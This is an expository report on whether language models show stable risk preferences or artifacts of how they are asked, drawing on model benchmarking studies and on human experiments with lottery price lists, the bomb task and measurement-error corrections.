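# Do Language Models Have Stable Preferences, or Only Artifacts of How They Are Asked?

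## What a preference is and what would make it an artifact

People now let large language models make trade-offs, such as how to divide savings between a safe fund and a promising one. Instructions rarely cover every trade-off, so the outcome depends on which option the model favors when nobody has told it what to do. Economists, psychologists and AI safety researchers have tried to measure what models favor by using lotteries, tables of prices, pairs of outcomes and questionnaires, all taken from experiments on people. They report the results as the models' preferences, but there is disagreement over whether the results describe the model or mostly reflect the test.

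Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is playing a choice game and offers it either 9 tokens of play money for certain or a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The model takes the 9. The researcher then puts the same offer in a list of eleven, with sure amounts ranging from 5 to 15 tokens, and asks for all the answers together. This time the model chooses the gamble over the sure 9 tokens, although the odds and amounts in that offer haven't changed. What has the researcher learned about the model?

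The flip at exactly 9 tokens is an illustration, but the game is real, and researchers have measured an effect large enough to cause such a flip. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave several models each of the eleven offers 50 times and used the answers to estimate the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser values as much as the gamble. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, this amount differed by 1.459 tokens between the two layouts. If it were 8.5 tokens in one layout, it would be just under 10 in the other, and an offer of 9 would fall between the two. The layout made no difference for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or xAI's Grok 4.6.

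These results don't show that Opus 5 has no preference about risk, or that the other three have one. Explaining why requires some definitions.

### A disposition to choose

In this report, a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another. A disposition can exist without being exercised. Dry salt is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water, and a chooser prefers tea to coffee if it would take the tea when given the choice. In *Preferences*, the philosopher Guala defends a similar account and adds that the disposition depends on beliefs. In his example, Tony and Vincent both dine at Pizza Bella Napoli, Vincent because he likes it best and Tony because he believes his favourite place is closed. They behave the same way despite having opposite preferences. Similarly, if a model once chooses 9 guaranteed tokens over a gamble, it may lean towards certainty, but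 it may also have got the odds wrong or treated the question as a request for prudent advice.

The definition doesn't specify what goes on inside the chooser, so having a preference doesn't imply feeling or consciousness. In Guala's example, Tony refuses pepperoni pizza on three evenings after a bout of food poisoning, once from a gut feeling, once after thinking it over and once from habit. He has the same preference each time. Hiring committees also have preferences in this sense, and so do hermit crabs, which give up a poor shell more readily than a good one when experimenters shock them.

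Definitions of preference differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which requires more of the chooser than a disposition does. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, but most economists did not adopt his definition. The dispositional view falls between these two because it treats choices as evidence of a preference, not as the preference itself. It suits language models because a proposed disposition can be tested by collecting more choices. But it explains little, since a model's preference for certainty could have many different causes.

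Utility is a number assigned to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. Economists once used the word to mean a quantity of pleasure. Now they start from the ordering of preferences and choose numbers to match, which works only if the ordering is consistent. If a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utilities can represent her preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. A dealer could also exploit her by charging ten cents each time she swaps a stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps she would have her original stamp back and thirty cents less, and the dealer could repeat the process until she ran out of money.

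For gambles the usual rule is expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Set the utility of 0 tokens at 0 and that of 20 tokens at 1. The gamble in the opening example is then worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Taking the sure 9 tokens implies that the model gives them a utility of at least 0.5, and gambling implies a utility of at most 0.5. The same utility can produce both answers only if it is exactly 0.5, which makes the model indifferent. A single flip could therefore reflect indifference, without the preference being unstable. A shift of nearly one and a half tokens in the average switching point, over hundreds of answers, is much harder to explain by indifference.

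### Procedure invariance, artifacts and traits

An elicitation method is the task, with its rules, by which a researcher draws a preference out. It might be a forced choice, which allows only the listed options, or a price list, an ordered table of choices in which the row where the chooser switches gives the score. Theories of rational choice assume that the method does not matter. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2012), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, call this assumption procedure invariance: equivalent ways of eliciting a preference must give the same ordering. A violation fits in two lines:

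- In a direct choice, a player takes bet P over bet D.
- When naming selling prices, the same player asks more for D than for P.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* recounts an experiment in which visitors to a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets and also priced each one. Bet P gave them 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and otherwise they lost 24. Bet D gave them 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and otherwise they lost 5. Of the players who chose P, 87% put the higher price on D.

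Such a reversal has two possible sources. If each price is worth as much to the player as the bet, the player's preferences are circular, like the stamp collector's. The player prefers P to D, values D the same as its price, prefers that price to the lower price of P, and values P's price the same as P. Otherwise, the prices and the choices express different preferences, and the method causes the reversal. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman designed an experiment to distinguish the two. By Slovic's account, about 10% of the reversals were truly circular, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance, mostly because people overpriced the long shot.

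Slovic uses a separate term, description invariance, for the requirement that rewording the options should not change the preference. The layout change in the opening example is somewhere between a rewording and a new procedure. The distinction matters little for interpreting a score, because either kind of change can expose an elicitation artifact, which is a regularity in answers that the elicitation method produces and that disappears when the method changes. An artifact can be perfectly regular and appear in every replication, as long as they all use the same test.

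In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) showed twelve models two investment portfolios labelled A and B. In some questions the two were identical, so a model should have split its choices evenly. Several models, including Gemma 4 (31B) and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, put practically all their weight on one label, while Llama 3.1 (8B) came much closer to an even split. Someone who saw only the answers might mistake this for a strong preference for portfolio A. Yet all twelve models always favoured the better portfolio when one had both a higher return and a lower risk. A model can therefore have a habit of answering by position and still respond to what the options contain, and the habit matters most when the options are close.

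A trait is at the opposite extreme from an artifact. It is a disposition that differs between models, persists across methods and settings, and predicts behaviour outside the test. A preference requires much less. For example, a model may reliably prefer 9 sure tokens to one particular gamble without being at all cautious in general.

### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model takes text as input and gives, as output, a score for every token that could come next. In this sense a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and has nothing to do with the play money. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. If u(i) is the score of token i, then

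P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, which is called sampling, appends it to the text and starts again. If the model writes out some reasoning before it answers, that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer.

τ is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. Suppose "A" scores one point higher than "B" and no other token has a real chance. With these scores fixed, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero. A model's answers can therefore vary while its leaning stays the same, and at a low temperature a model with only a slight leaning can give the same answer every time.

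The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, a developer adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, most of it written by people, including text about money and risk. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for answers that raters or automatic checks approve. Both stages make lasting changes to the weights, whereas an instruction in the prompt changes behaviour only while it stays in the input, as Buchanan and Foster point out. The same is true of the system prompt, which is text that the company deploying the model places before the user's messages to set the model's role and rules. A preference measured under one system prompt may therefore be partly an effect of that prompt.

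A model has no access to earlier conversations unless someone puts them back into the input, as products with a memory feature do. So fifty repetitions in separate sessions differ from fifty interviews with one person, who would remember the earlier answers and might try to stick to them. The two layouts of the opening example also give the model different material. When all eleven amounts appear in one text, the model can use the whole range to answer. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older OpenAI models came closer to maximising the average payoff in that layout, and they conjecture that it made the calculation easier.

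### Stability and consistency

People who call a preference stable may mean that the same question gets the same answer again, that the answer stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter, or that the chooser behaves similarly in quite different tasks. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so separate terms are useful. Here, stability means that the answer stays the same when the question is repeated or changed in irrelevant ways. Consistency means similar behaviour across larger changes, such as different tasks, stakes or settings. Mikaelson and colleagues make much the same distinction.

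They measure stability under repetition by how widely the certainty equivalent spreads over runs of one prompt, which psychologists would call test-retest reliability. The spread was 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and below 0.04 for the three other leading models. A larger spread means less stability, so the paper's description of Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" is backwards. To test stability under irrelevant changes, which corresponds to parallel-forms reliability, they wrote 37 rewordings of the game, such as replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times", and 31 versions with one extra sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday."

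Stable preferences can still be inconsistent. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly moved under any of these changes, and in a separate test with dollars it valued a ten-dollar gamble at its average payoff. But when the average payoff rose to ten million dollars, it valued the gamble at about 8% less than that. This kind of inconsistency need not be a defect, because a person can sensibly take risks with pocket money that they would not take with a pension. It would be harder to justify answers that changed with the day of the week.

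Distinguishing a preference from an artifact requires a judgement about what ought to matter to the model, and that judgement can be hard to make. One of the 31 extra sentences tells the model that its tokens convert to compute credits. Mikaelson and colleagues count this among the changes that should not affect a genuine preference. Elsewhere they link tokens to extra GPU cores, the processors that models run on, and treat the model's reaction as a matter of consistency. But a model that learns its tokens can buy something has arguably been given a reason to choose differently. Any stability score depends on decisions like this one, so it is worth looking at the list of changes before the score.

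### Four answers

What the researcher in the opening example learned depends on what a preference is. Slovic begins his article with an old joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had already used to illustrate three views of values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Similarly, values might exist as body temperature does, so that people report them with some error; people might know them exactly, as they know the multiplication table; or asking about values might create them. For language models, four positions are worth distinguishing.

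On one view, a model has general preferences, and each method measures them with its own error. The flip in the example would then be a measurement error, and a better method, or an average over many methods, would find the same preference everywhere. Research on people lends this view some support. Mellers, Weber and colleagues (1995) argue in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences* that people may change their strategy, or the weight they give to each attribute, from one task to the next while their underlying utilities stay constant. Reversed answers alone therefore do not prove that there are no stable preferences underneath.

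Another view is that a model's preferences depend on the setting. A model might be reliably cautious with a pension fund and reliably indifferent to risk in a token game. Different ways of measuring its preferences should then agree within a setting but disagree across settings. There is some evidence for this view in Opus 5. Mikaelson and colleagues found that in nine of thirteen scenarios, realistic detail made the model more cautious than would be expected from the numbers alone.

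Slovic himself favours the view that preferences are "constructed—not merely revealed" when somebody asks. A constructed preference still responds to the options and can be regular enough to predict, but the prediction has to take the question into account. If this is right for models, each of the two layouts produced a leaning, towards 9 tokens or towards the gamble, rather than misreading an existing one.

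The most deflationary position is that models have only response patterns, such as a tendency to choose the first option or the letter A. This can be tested by swapping the options or making them identical, and checking whether the model still chooses the same position or letter. Buchanan and Foster found such patterns when they gave models identical portfolios. The same models also consistently chose the better portfolio when the two differed, so response patterns don't explain all of their choices.

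The models that did not flip are also hard to interpret. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate each option's average payoff and choose the larger, which is the same however the question is laid out. Such a choice still counts as a preference on Guala's definition, which applies regardless of what produces the choice, but it may reveal nothing about the model's attitude to risk. GPT-5.6 Sol's growing caution with larger sums suggests that it does not make all of its choices this way.

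## How lottery lists and the bomb task measure attitudes to risk

A chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff is risk-neutral. A risk-averse chooser accepts a lower average in return for less uncertainty, and a risk-seeking one accepts a lower average for the chance of a bigger prize. In *How to reveal people's preferences*, Csermely and Rabas (2017) count about twenty methods, published since the early 2000s, for measuring how much lower an average a chooser will accept. Most of them turn a few choices between lotteries into a single number, which depends on assumptions about utility as well as on the choices.

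### The price list, row by row

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) popularised the best-known instrument, a list of ten choices between two lotteries. In each row, the participant chooses between Option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The prizes stay the same, but the chance of winning the higher prize in each option rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. After the participant has completed the list, the experimenter picks one row at random and plays the chosen option for money. Participants see the odds and prizes but have to work out each option's average payoff themselves.

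| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average of A ($) | Average of B ($) | A minus B ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.640 | 0.475 | 1.165 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.680 | 0.850 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.720 | 1.225 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.760 | 1.600 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.800 | 1.975 | −0.175 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.840 | 2.350 | −0.510 |
| 7 | 70% | 1.880 | 2.725 | −0.845 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.920 | 3.100 | −1.180 |
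| 9 | 90% | 1.960 | 3.475 | −1.515 |
| 10 | 100% | 2.000 | 3.850 | −1.850 |

Option A has the higher average payoff in the first four rows and Option B in the other six, so a risk-neutral participant chooses A four times and then switches. Anyone who stays with A for longer accepts a lower average payoff in exchange for less risk. The difference grows with each row and is 17.5 cents in row 5 and 51 cents in row 6. The score is the number of safe choices, meaning choices of A. About two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants made more than four safe choices.

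### From a switching row to a number

The count ranks participants, but it can't be compared with the score from a different task. For that, researchers assume a formula for utility. The usual one is

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

with the natural logarithm of x taking its place when r = 1. Here x is the prize and r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When r is 0, utility rises in proportion to money and the chooser is risk-neutral. When r is positive, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. At r = 0.5, for instance, an extra cent on top of a four-dollar prize adds half as much as an extra cent on top of a one-dollar prize. A negative r describes a risk-seeker.

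Economists call this constant relative risk aversion because multiplying every prize by the same amount doesn't change which option is better. Multiplying every prize by 20, for example, multiplies every utility by 20^(1−r). But when Holt and Laury paid twenty times as much in cash, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0. GPT-5.6 Sol also became more cautious with larger sums, which doesn't fit a constant r either. It is therefore safest to treat an estimate of r as describing choices at roughly the stakes of the test.

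To find the r that goes with a switching row, let p be the chance of the higher prize. A and B are equally good when

p × 2^(1−r) + (1−p) × 1.6^(1−r) = p × 3.85^(1−r) + (1−p) × 0.1^(1−r).

The divisor 1−r appears in every term and cancels out. Collecting the terms in p gives

p / (1−p) = (1.6^(1−r) − 0.1^(1−r)) / (3.85^(1−r) − 2^(1−r)).

At r = 0.5 the powers are square roots, and the right-hand side is 0.949 / 0.548, or about 1.73, so p is about 63%. A chooser with this r takes A in row 6, where the chance is 60%, and B in row 7, where it is 70%, making six safe choices.

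Other values of r produce the same six safe choices, as long as the point of indifference falls between 60% and 70%. Solving the equation numerically gives r = 0.41 for p = 0.6 and r = 0.68 for p = 0.7, so six safe choices imply an r between those two values. Four safe choices imply an r between −0.15 and 0.15, so a participant classed as risk-neutral may still be slightly averse to risk or slightly fond of it.

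### Answers that fit no value of r

Suppose a participant takes A in rows 1 to 4, B in row 5, A again in row 6 and B from there on. Taking B in row 5 requires an r below 0.15, and taking A in row 6 requires one above 0.41, so no single value fits both choices. Holt and Laury score such a participant by the total number of safe choices, here five, which implies an r between 0.15 and 0.41. No value in that range is consistent with either the choice in row 5 or the choice in row 6.

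The practice does little harm if few people switch more than once. In Holt and Laury's first round, 28 of 212 participants went back to A after choosing B, and 14 did so in the last round. Most of these participants still had a clear dividing line between their A and B choices, with a few stray answers on either side.

Multiple switching is usually a sign of confusion. Bruner (2011), in *Multiple switching behaviour in multiple price lists*, read participants a script stressing that only one decision would determine their earnings. With the script, only 2.3% of participants switched more than once in one format, compared with 13.3% without it. In the other format, the share was 6.7% instead of 25.8%. The script probably cleared up a misunderstanding, since it is hard to see why it would change anyone's taste for risk. Confusion may not explain every case, though, because someone who is nearly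 indifferent around the switching point could also waver between neighbouring rows.

Some researchers prevent the problem by letting participants choose only one switching row, as Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) did in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*. Every participant then gets a clear score, but the researchers lose the evidence that would have shown who hadn't understood the task.

A dominated choice, meaning one that is worse whatever the person's attitude to risk, can't be explained by indifference. In row 10, Option A is certain to pay $2.00 and Option B $3.85, so nobody who wants more money should take A. Holt and Laury saw this choice only twice, both times when the prizes were hypothetical.

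Confusion can also shift a score without leaving any such trace. In *Experimental methods*, Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025) had students make an initial choice, complete 24 unpaid practice rounds of rolling dice and recording the results, and then make a final choice. Students who made recording errors while practising price lists were more likely to look risk-averse afterwards, but the same errors had no such effect with a simpler task. Inattention causes a related problem. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (2025) estimates that ignoring it in a complex but common task biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50%.

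### The bomb task

*The "bomb" risk elicitation task* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) replaced the ten choices with one. The participant sees 100 boxes, one of which contains a bomb, and decides how many to collect. Each box earns ten euro cents. In the paper version, the participant names a number. In the computer version, one box disappears every second until the participant presses a stop button. The experimenter draws a number to determine which box held the bomb only after the participant has decided. A participant who collected that box loses all the earnings.

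Someone who collects k boxes keeps the money with probability (100−k)/100. Forty boxes are worth €4.00 × 0.6 = €2.40 on average, fifty are worth €5.00 × 0.5 = €2.50, and sixty are worth €2.40 again. A risk-neutral participant therefore collects 50.

For other attitudes to risk, the best k maximises (100−k) × k^(1−r). One more box raises the utility of surviving and lowers the chance of it. The two effects balance when

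(1−r)(100−k) = k, which gives k = 100(1−r)/(2−r).

At r = 0 this is 50, and at r = 0.5 it is about 33. The formula holds only for r below 1. From 1 upwards, the utility of earning nothing is minus infinity, and since every possible answer carries some chance of earning nothing, the formula cannot rank them. Solving for r instead turns a number of boxes into a score:

r = (100−2k)/(100−k).

Crosetto and Filippin write utility as x^r, so their 0.85 equals 0.15 in the convention used here. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which convention each one uses.

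The bomb task has advantages over the price list. Nobody can switch twice, and the answer can fall anywhere on a fine scale that covers risk-seeking as well as risk aversion. A respondent can still give a dominated answer, since collecting none or all of the boxes guarantees earning nothing.

One weakness of the bomb task is that a careless answer barely lowers the average payoff, by less than two cents for someone who collects 46 boxes instead of 50. Another is that 50 is both the risk-neutral answer and the middle of the scale. In the computer version, 14.7% of participants chose exactly 50, and their scores don't show who calculated the answer and who just picked the middle. To check whether the midpoint drove their results, Crosetto and Filippin ran a version with 25 boxes, each worth more, so that nobody could choose exactly half. The share of risk-averse participants was again 52.1%,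 although the average number of boxes collected, scaled up to 100, was higher.

### One chooser, two tasks

With a single r behind both tasks, each score on the price list predicts a range of boxes.

| Safe choices | Implied r | Boxes collected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 53 to 60 |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 46 to 53 |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 37 to 46 |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 24 to 37 |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 3 to 24 |

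A hypothetical participant makes six safe choices on the price list and then collects 46 boxes, close to the average of 46.5 in Crosetto and Filippin's computer version. The six safe choices imply an r of at least 0.41, which predicts no more than 37 boxes. Collecting 46 boxes implies an r of (100−92)/(100−46), or about 0.15. Because boxes come in whole numbers, r could be anywhere between 0.13 and 0.17, which is still well below 0.41. With an r of 0.15, the participant should have switched to B one or two rows earlier.

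Neither answer is a mistake on its own. They contradict each other only if the same r and the same utility formula apply to both tasks. The participant may have made a mistake in one task, the formula may be wrong, or the participant may really be more cautious when filling in a list than when collecting boxes.

A mistake would have cost the participant little. If the true r is 0.15, the participant is nearly indifferent in row 5, and the real error is choosing A in row 6, where A is equivalent to a certain $1.84 and B to a certain $2.19. The loss of 35 cents matters only if the experimenter happens to pick that row out of ten. If the true r is 0.5, collecting 46 boxes instead of 33 lowers the value of the gamble from €1.48 to €1.34. With so little at stake, one contradictory pair of answers is weak evidence about a person or a model. A contradiction that persists over many repetitions is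 more informative.

Holzmeister and Stefan use the same comparison as a test, calling a pair of answers stable if the implied ranges of r overlap. Fewer than half of the pairs in their experiment passed. They prefer this test to a correlation, which can be perfect even when the two tasks imply different risk attitudes for every participant. In their example, half of the participants collect 60 boxes in the bomb task and pick a cautious lottery in another task, while the other half collect 70 boxes and pick a slightly less cautious lottery. The participants rank in the same order in both tasks, but all of them come out as risk-seeking in the bomb task and risk-averse in the lottery task.

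### Four other instruments

The certainty-equivalent list keeps one gamble fixed and varies the sure amount beside it, as in the token game with its 50% chance of 20 tokens. The certainty equivalent c satisfies c^(1−r) = 0.5 × 20^(1−r), so

c = 20 × 0.5^(1/(1−r)).

An r of 0.5 gives 5 tokens, and an r of 0.15 gives about 8.9. The arithmetic is simple because the gamble has only one average to work out, and the result is meaningful even without a utility formula. But putting the choices in a list may change them. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list. They suggest the payment rule could be responsible. When one randomly chosen row is paid out, the whole list becomes a kind of lottery, and people who don't follow expected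 utility may respond to the list as a whole.

A simpler method is to offer a few lotteries in order of risk and ask for one choice. In *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (2013), Crosetto and Filippin used five, each with two equally likely prizes: €4 or €4, €6 or €3, €8 or €2, €10 or €1, and €12 or nothing. The average rises by 50 cents at each step. Someone with an r of 0.5 takes the third lottery. Someone with an r of 0.15 takes the last, as does anyone who is risk-neutral or risk-seeking, so the task can't distinguish between them.

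The investment game also cannot distinguish risk-neutral from risk-seeking participants, because both should invest everything. The participant receives €4 and decides how much to invest, with an even chance that the investment returns two and a half times its value or nothing. An r of 0.5 implies investing €1.33, and an r of 0.15 implies investing €3.39. The game's scale is much finer than that of a choice among five lotteries, and its setting is familiar.

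Both tasks let the participant choose a sure €4. Crosetto and Filippin argue that participants treat this sum as a benchmark and feel anything below it as a loss. The score would then mix risk aversion with loss aversion, which means disliking a loss more than one likes an equal gain. They point out that men invested €2.93 on average and women €2.25, whereas in the bomb task, which has no sure prize, men and women collected almost the same number of boxes. This evidence is indirect because the comparison didn't measure loss aversion separately.

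In the balloon task, each pump adds money and the participant can stop at any time, but loses the earnings if the balloon bursts. The original version doesn't reveal the odds of bursting, so stopping early may reflect caution or a pessimistic guess about those odds. Crosetto and Filippin reduced this ambiguity by announcing a maximum of 100 pumps. Even so, participants rated the task the hardest of the five, at 4.43 on a ten-point scale, against 2.76 for the bomb task.

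Bursting also truncates the scores. The experimenters set the balloon to burst at 62 pumps, so they couldn't tell a participant who wanted to stop at 65 from one who would have gone on to 90. The bomb task avoids this because participants learn the outcome only after they stop.

Revealing the outcome causes further trouble when participants play again. After a practice round in a pilot of the bomb task, Crosetto and Filippin showed people where the bomb had been, and their next choices depended heavily on what they had seen. Some who had been lucky stopped earlier the next time, as if they expected their luck to run out. The same problem can arise for a language model when earlier rounds and their results remain in the input.

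## Why the same person gets different scores on different tasks

The participant who made six safe choices and then collected 46 boxes was hypothetical, but real people are often inconsistent in this way. Psychologists noticed it in the 1960s. Holzmeister and Stefan gathered about 90 correlations between pairs of risk tasks from earlier experiments, and the correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.86. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other.) Researchers now give language models the same kinds of tasks, so the human results show how much disagreement to expect even from people who seem to have preferences in ordinary life.

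### How well the scores agree

In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin six behavioural tasks, which measure risk preferences through people's choices instead of their descriptions of themselves. Participants' risk preferences were inconsistent across the tasks, whether the researchers compared absolute scores, rank orders or the parameters of prospect theory, a model in which people can overweight small probabilities and feel losses more than gains. The inconsistency remained after the researchers accounted for measurement error and participants' skill with numbers.

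The same people also took part in a wider study by Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, which compared 39 measures, nine of them behavioural. The average correlation between the behavioural measures was 0.08. The researchers also ranked everyone by risk-taking on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the behavioural measures, these averages bunched in the middle almost as much as random ranks would. They would have spread out more if some people had consistently ranked near the top and others near the bottom.

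Some of those tasks were very different from one another, such as pumping up a balloon and reacting to traffic scenes. Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks that were more alike: the bomb task, a certainty-equivalent list, the Holt and Laury list and a single choice among six lotteries. They scaled the prizes so that a risk-neutral student could expect about €12 from each task. The rank correlations were higher, at 0.22 to 0.37. About 72% of the students were risk-averse in all four tasks, and the rest made a risk-seeking choice at least once. On average, each student's implied ranges of r overlapped in 2.8 of the six pairs of tasks. Holzmeister and Stefan then simulated students by drawing each of the four answers separately from the real students' answers. The simulated students were about as consistent across tasks as the real ones.

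Csermely and Rabas gave 96 people nine price lists in the same table format, with amounts set so that switching in a given row implied the same r in every list. The lists differed in which quantity changed from row to row and in whether one of the two options was a sure amount. When the odds of a lottery changed against a fixed sure amount, most participants looked strongly risk-seeking. When both options were lotteries and the higher prizes changed, most looked risk-averse. Only 11% of the rank correlations among the lists and two questionnaire items passed the researchers' strict significance test. That figure may understate the agreement, because with 96 people a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to pass. Two of the six correlations in the Innsbruck experiment would have failed by that standard.

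People also give different answers when they repeat the same task. Csermely and Rabas had each participant repeat three of the nine lists within about half an hour, without telling them that the lists were repeats. The rank correlation between the first and second answers was between 0.16 and 0.51, depending on the list. Only about 32 people repeated any one list, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but even the highest leaves room for a lot of error in the answers.

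Practice might help, since people may need experience with a gamble to find out how they feel about it. In the dice-rolling experiment by Caferra and colleagues, choices before and after practice had a rank correlation of 0.69 on a ten-row price list and 0.73 on a twenty-row list, but only 0.34 and 0.37 on two simpler tasks that each asked for a single choice among a few lotteries. Caferra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that behaviour changed more on the price lists, especially the more complex one. Two thirds of the students changed their score on the twenty-row list, against about a third on the ten-row list, but a finer scale also makes small changes easier to see. No group repeated the tasks without practising, so the experiment can't distinguish learning from ordinary inconsistency.

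### Measurement error

If people waver on one task, their scores on two tasks can't agree perfectly, even if the same attitude lies behind both. Psychologists have a standard correction for this. Suppose that each score is the sum of a real attitude and a random error. The reliability of a task is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. Random errors make both sets of scores vary more without making them vary together, so they pull the correlation towards zero. Undoing this gives

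r_true = r_observed / √(reliability_x × reliability_y),

where r now stands for a correlation, not for risk aversion. If the observed correlation is 0.20 and both tasks have a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.20 / √0.25 = 0.40.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a way to correct for such error in experiments that measure the same thing twice, for example with two similar lists. They tried it on four measures of risk preference from 819 students. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, applied it to 4,282 Dutch adults, who took four paid tasks and rated their own willingness to take risks.

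| Measures compared | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv: all four measures | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.71 |
| Bokern and colleagues: paid tasks with each other | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.88 |
| Same study: self-ratings with each other | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Same study: paid tasks with self-ratings | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

Measurement error thus explains much of the disagreement between some tasks but much less between others. Three of the four paid tasks in the Dutch study were price lists, which may be why the highest corrected correlation is so high. The correction did little to raise the correlations between the paid tasks and what people said about themselves.

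The size of the correction depends heavily on the reliability estimate used. Frey and colleagues retested 109 of their participants after six months, and the behavioural measures had an average correlation of 0.46 between the two sessions. Using that as the reliability raises their average correlation of 0.08 between measures to only about 0.17. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 33 long-running studies with 579,114 respondents. They put the reliability of behavioural measures at 0.25 and the average correlation between them at 0.20, which the formula raises to 0.80. Both corrected figures are rough because they apply the formula to averages, but the first suggests that the tasks have little in common and the second that they measure nearly the same thing.

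The larger figure may be too high because the formula assumes that the errors in two tasks are unrelated. If someone takes both tasks on the same day, a passing mood can push the two scores in the same direction and also make them differ from a retest months later, so the formula corrects too much. Frey and colleagues found that the formula inflated some correlations between behavioural tasks so strongly that they did not rely on the results, citing advice to use it only when reliability is at least 0.7.

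Bagaïni and colleagues also tested the error explanation by checking whether differences in reliability could account for why some pairs of measures agreed better than others. Reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement. This counts against error as the reason agreement differs from pair to pair, but it is less informative about whether error lowers agreement for all pairs.

In *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022) asked 1,601 members of a Dutch construction industry pension fund to choose one of four pensions, make five successive choices between a safer and a riskier pension, and divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment. Answers to the first two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.46, but answers to the third had a correlation of 0.01 with each of them. Only about 10% of the members gave answers to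 the second and third tasks that were both consistent with their answer to the first.

Goossens and colleagues then simulated 10,000 people with known attitudes to risk and let some of them answer at random. When half the answers were random, the simulated people's rankings were about as consistent across tasks as those of the real people. They offer this as a possible explanation for the puzzle and suggest that many of the real people were confused or didn't know what they preferred.

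The match shows that guessing could produce this much inconsistency, but so could other things. If people guessed equally often in all three tasks, guessing should have lowered all three correlations, yet one of them was 0.46. The third task also infers risk aversion from how people spread guaranteed money over time, which works only if the same utility formula governs both patience and risk. A correlation of 0.01 may mean that this task measures something else. The members typically said they were "sure" of their answers in all three tasks, and leaving out the fastest respondents hardly changed the results.

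### What the tasks add

Random answers can bias a score as well as blur it, and the direction of the bias depends on the task. Someone who tosses a coin for every row of the Holt and Laury list will make five safe choices on average and look mildly risk-averse. If the same person picks a random number of boxes in the bomb task, they will collect 50 on average and look risk-neutral. *Robust inference in risk elicitation tasks* reports that cognitive ability is related to noisy choices rather than to risk preferences. A researcher who ignores the noise could easily conclude that people with higher cognitive ability have different risk preferences.

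Crosetto and Filippin used simulations to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks' mechanics alone. They ran virtual participants through each task, first with fixed attitudes to risk, then with noise added to those attitudes, and then with some participants choosing at random. The simulated scores differed between tasks even though no virtual participant reacted to wording or layout. The differences between the real groups were still substantial after allowing for this effect. Each real participant took only one task, so the study compares average scores and can't show whether individuals are inconsistent.

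Part of the remaining difference may come from sure amounts, which Crosetto and Filippin suspect people use as a benchmark. In the experiment by Csermely and Rabas, lists with a sure amount on one side made people look less risk-averse, lowering the estimated r by about 0.5, and the effect was just as large when people repeated the lists. But in the Innsbruck experiment, students looked most risk-averse in the task that offered sure amounts in every row. Sure amounts evidently affect measured risk aversion, but nobody has a rule that predicts the direction.

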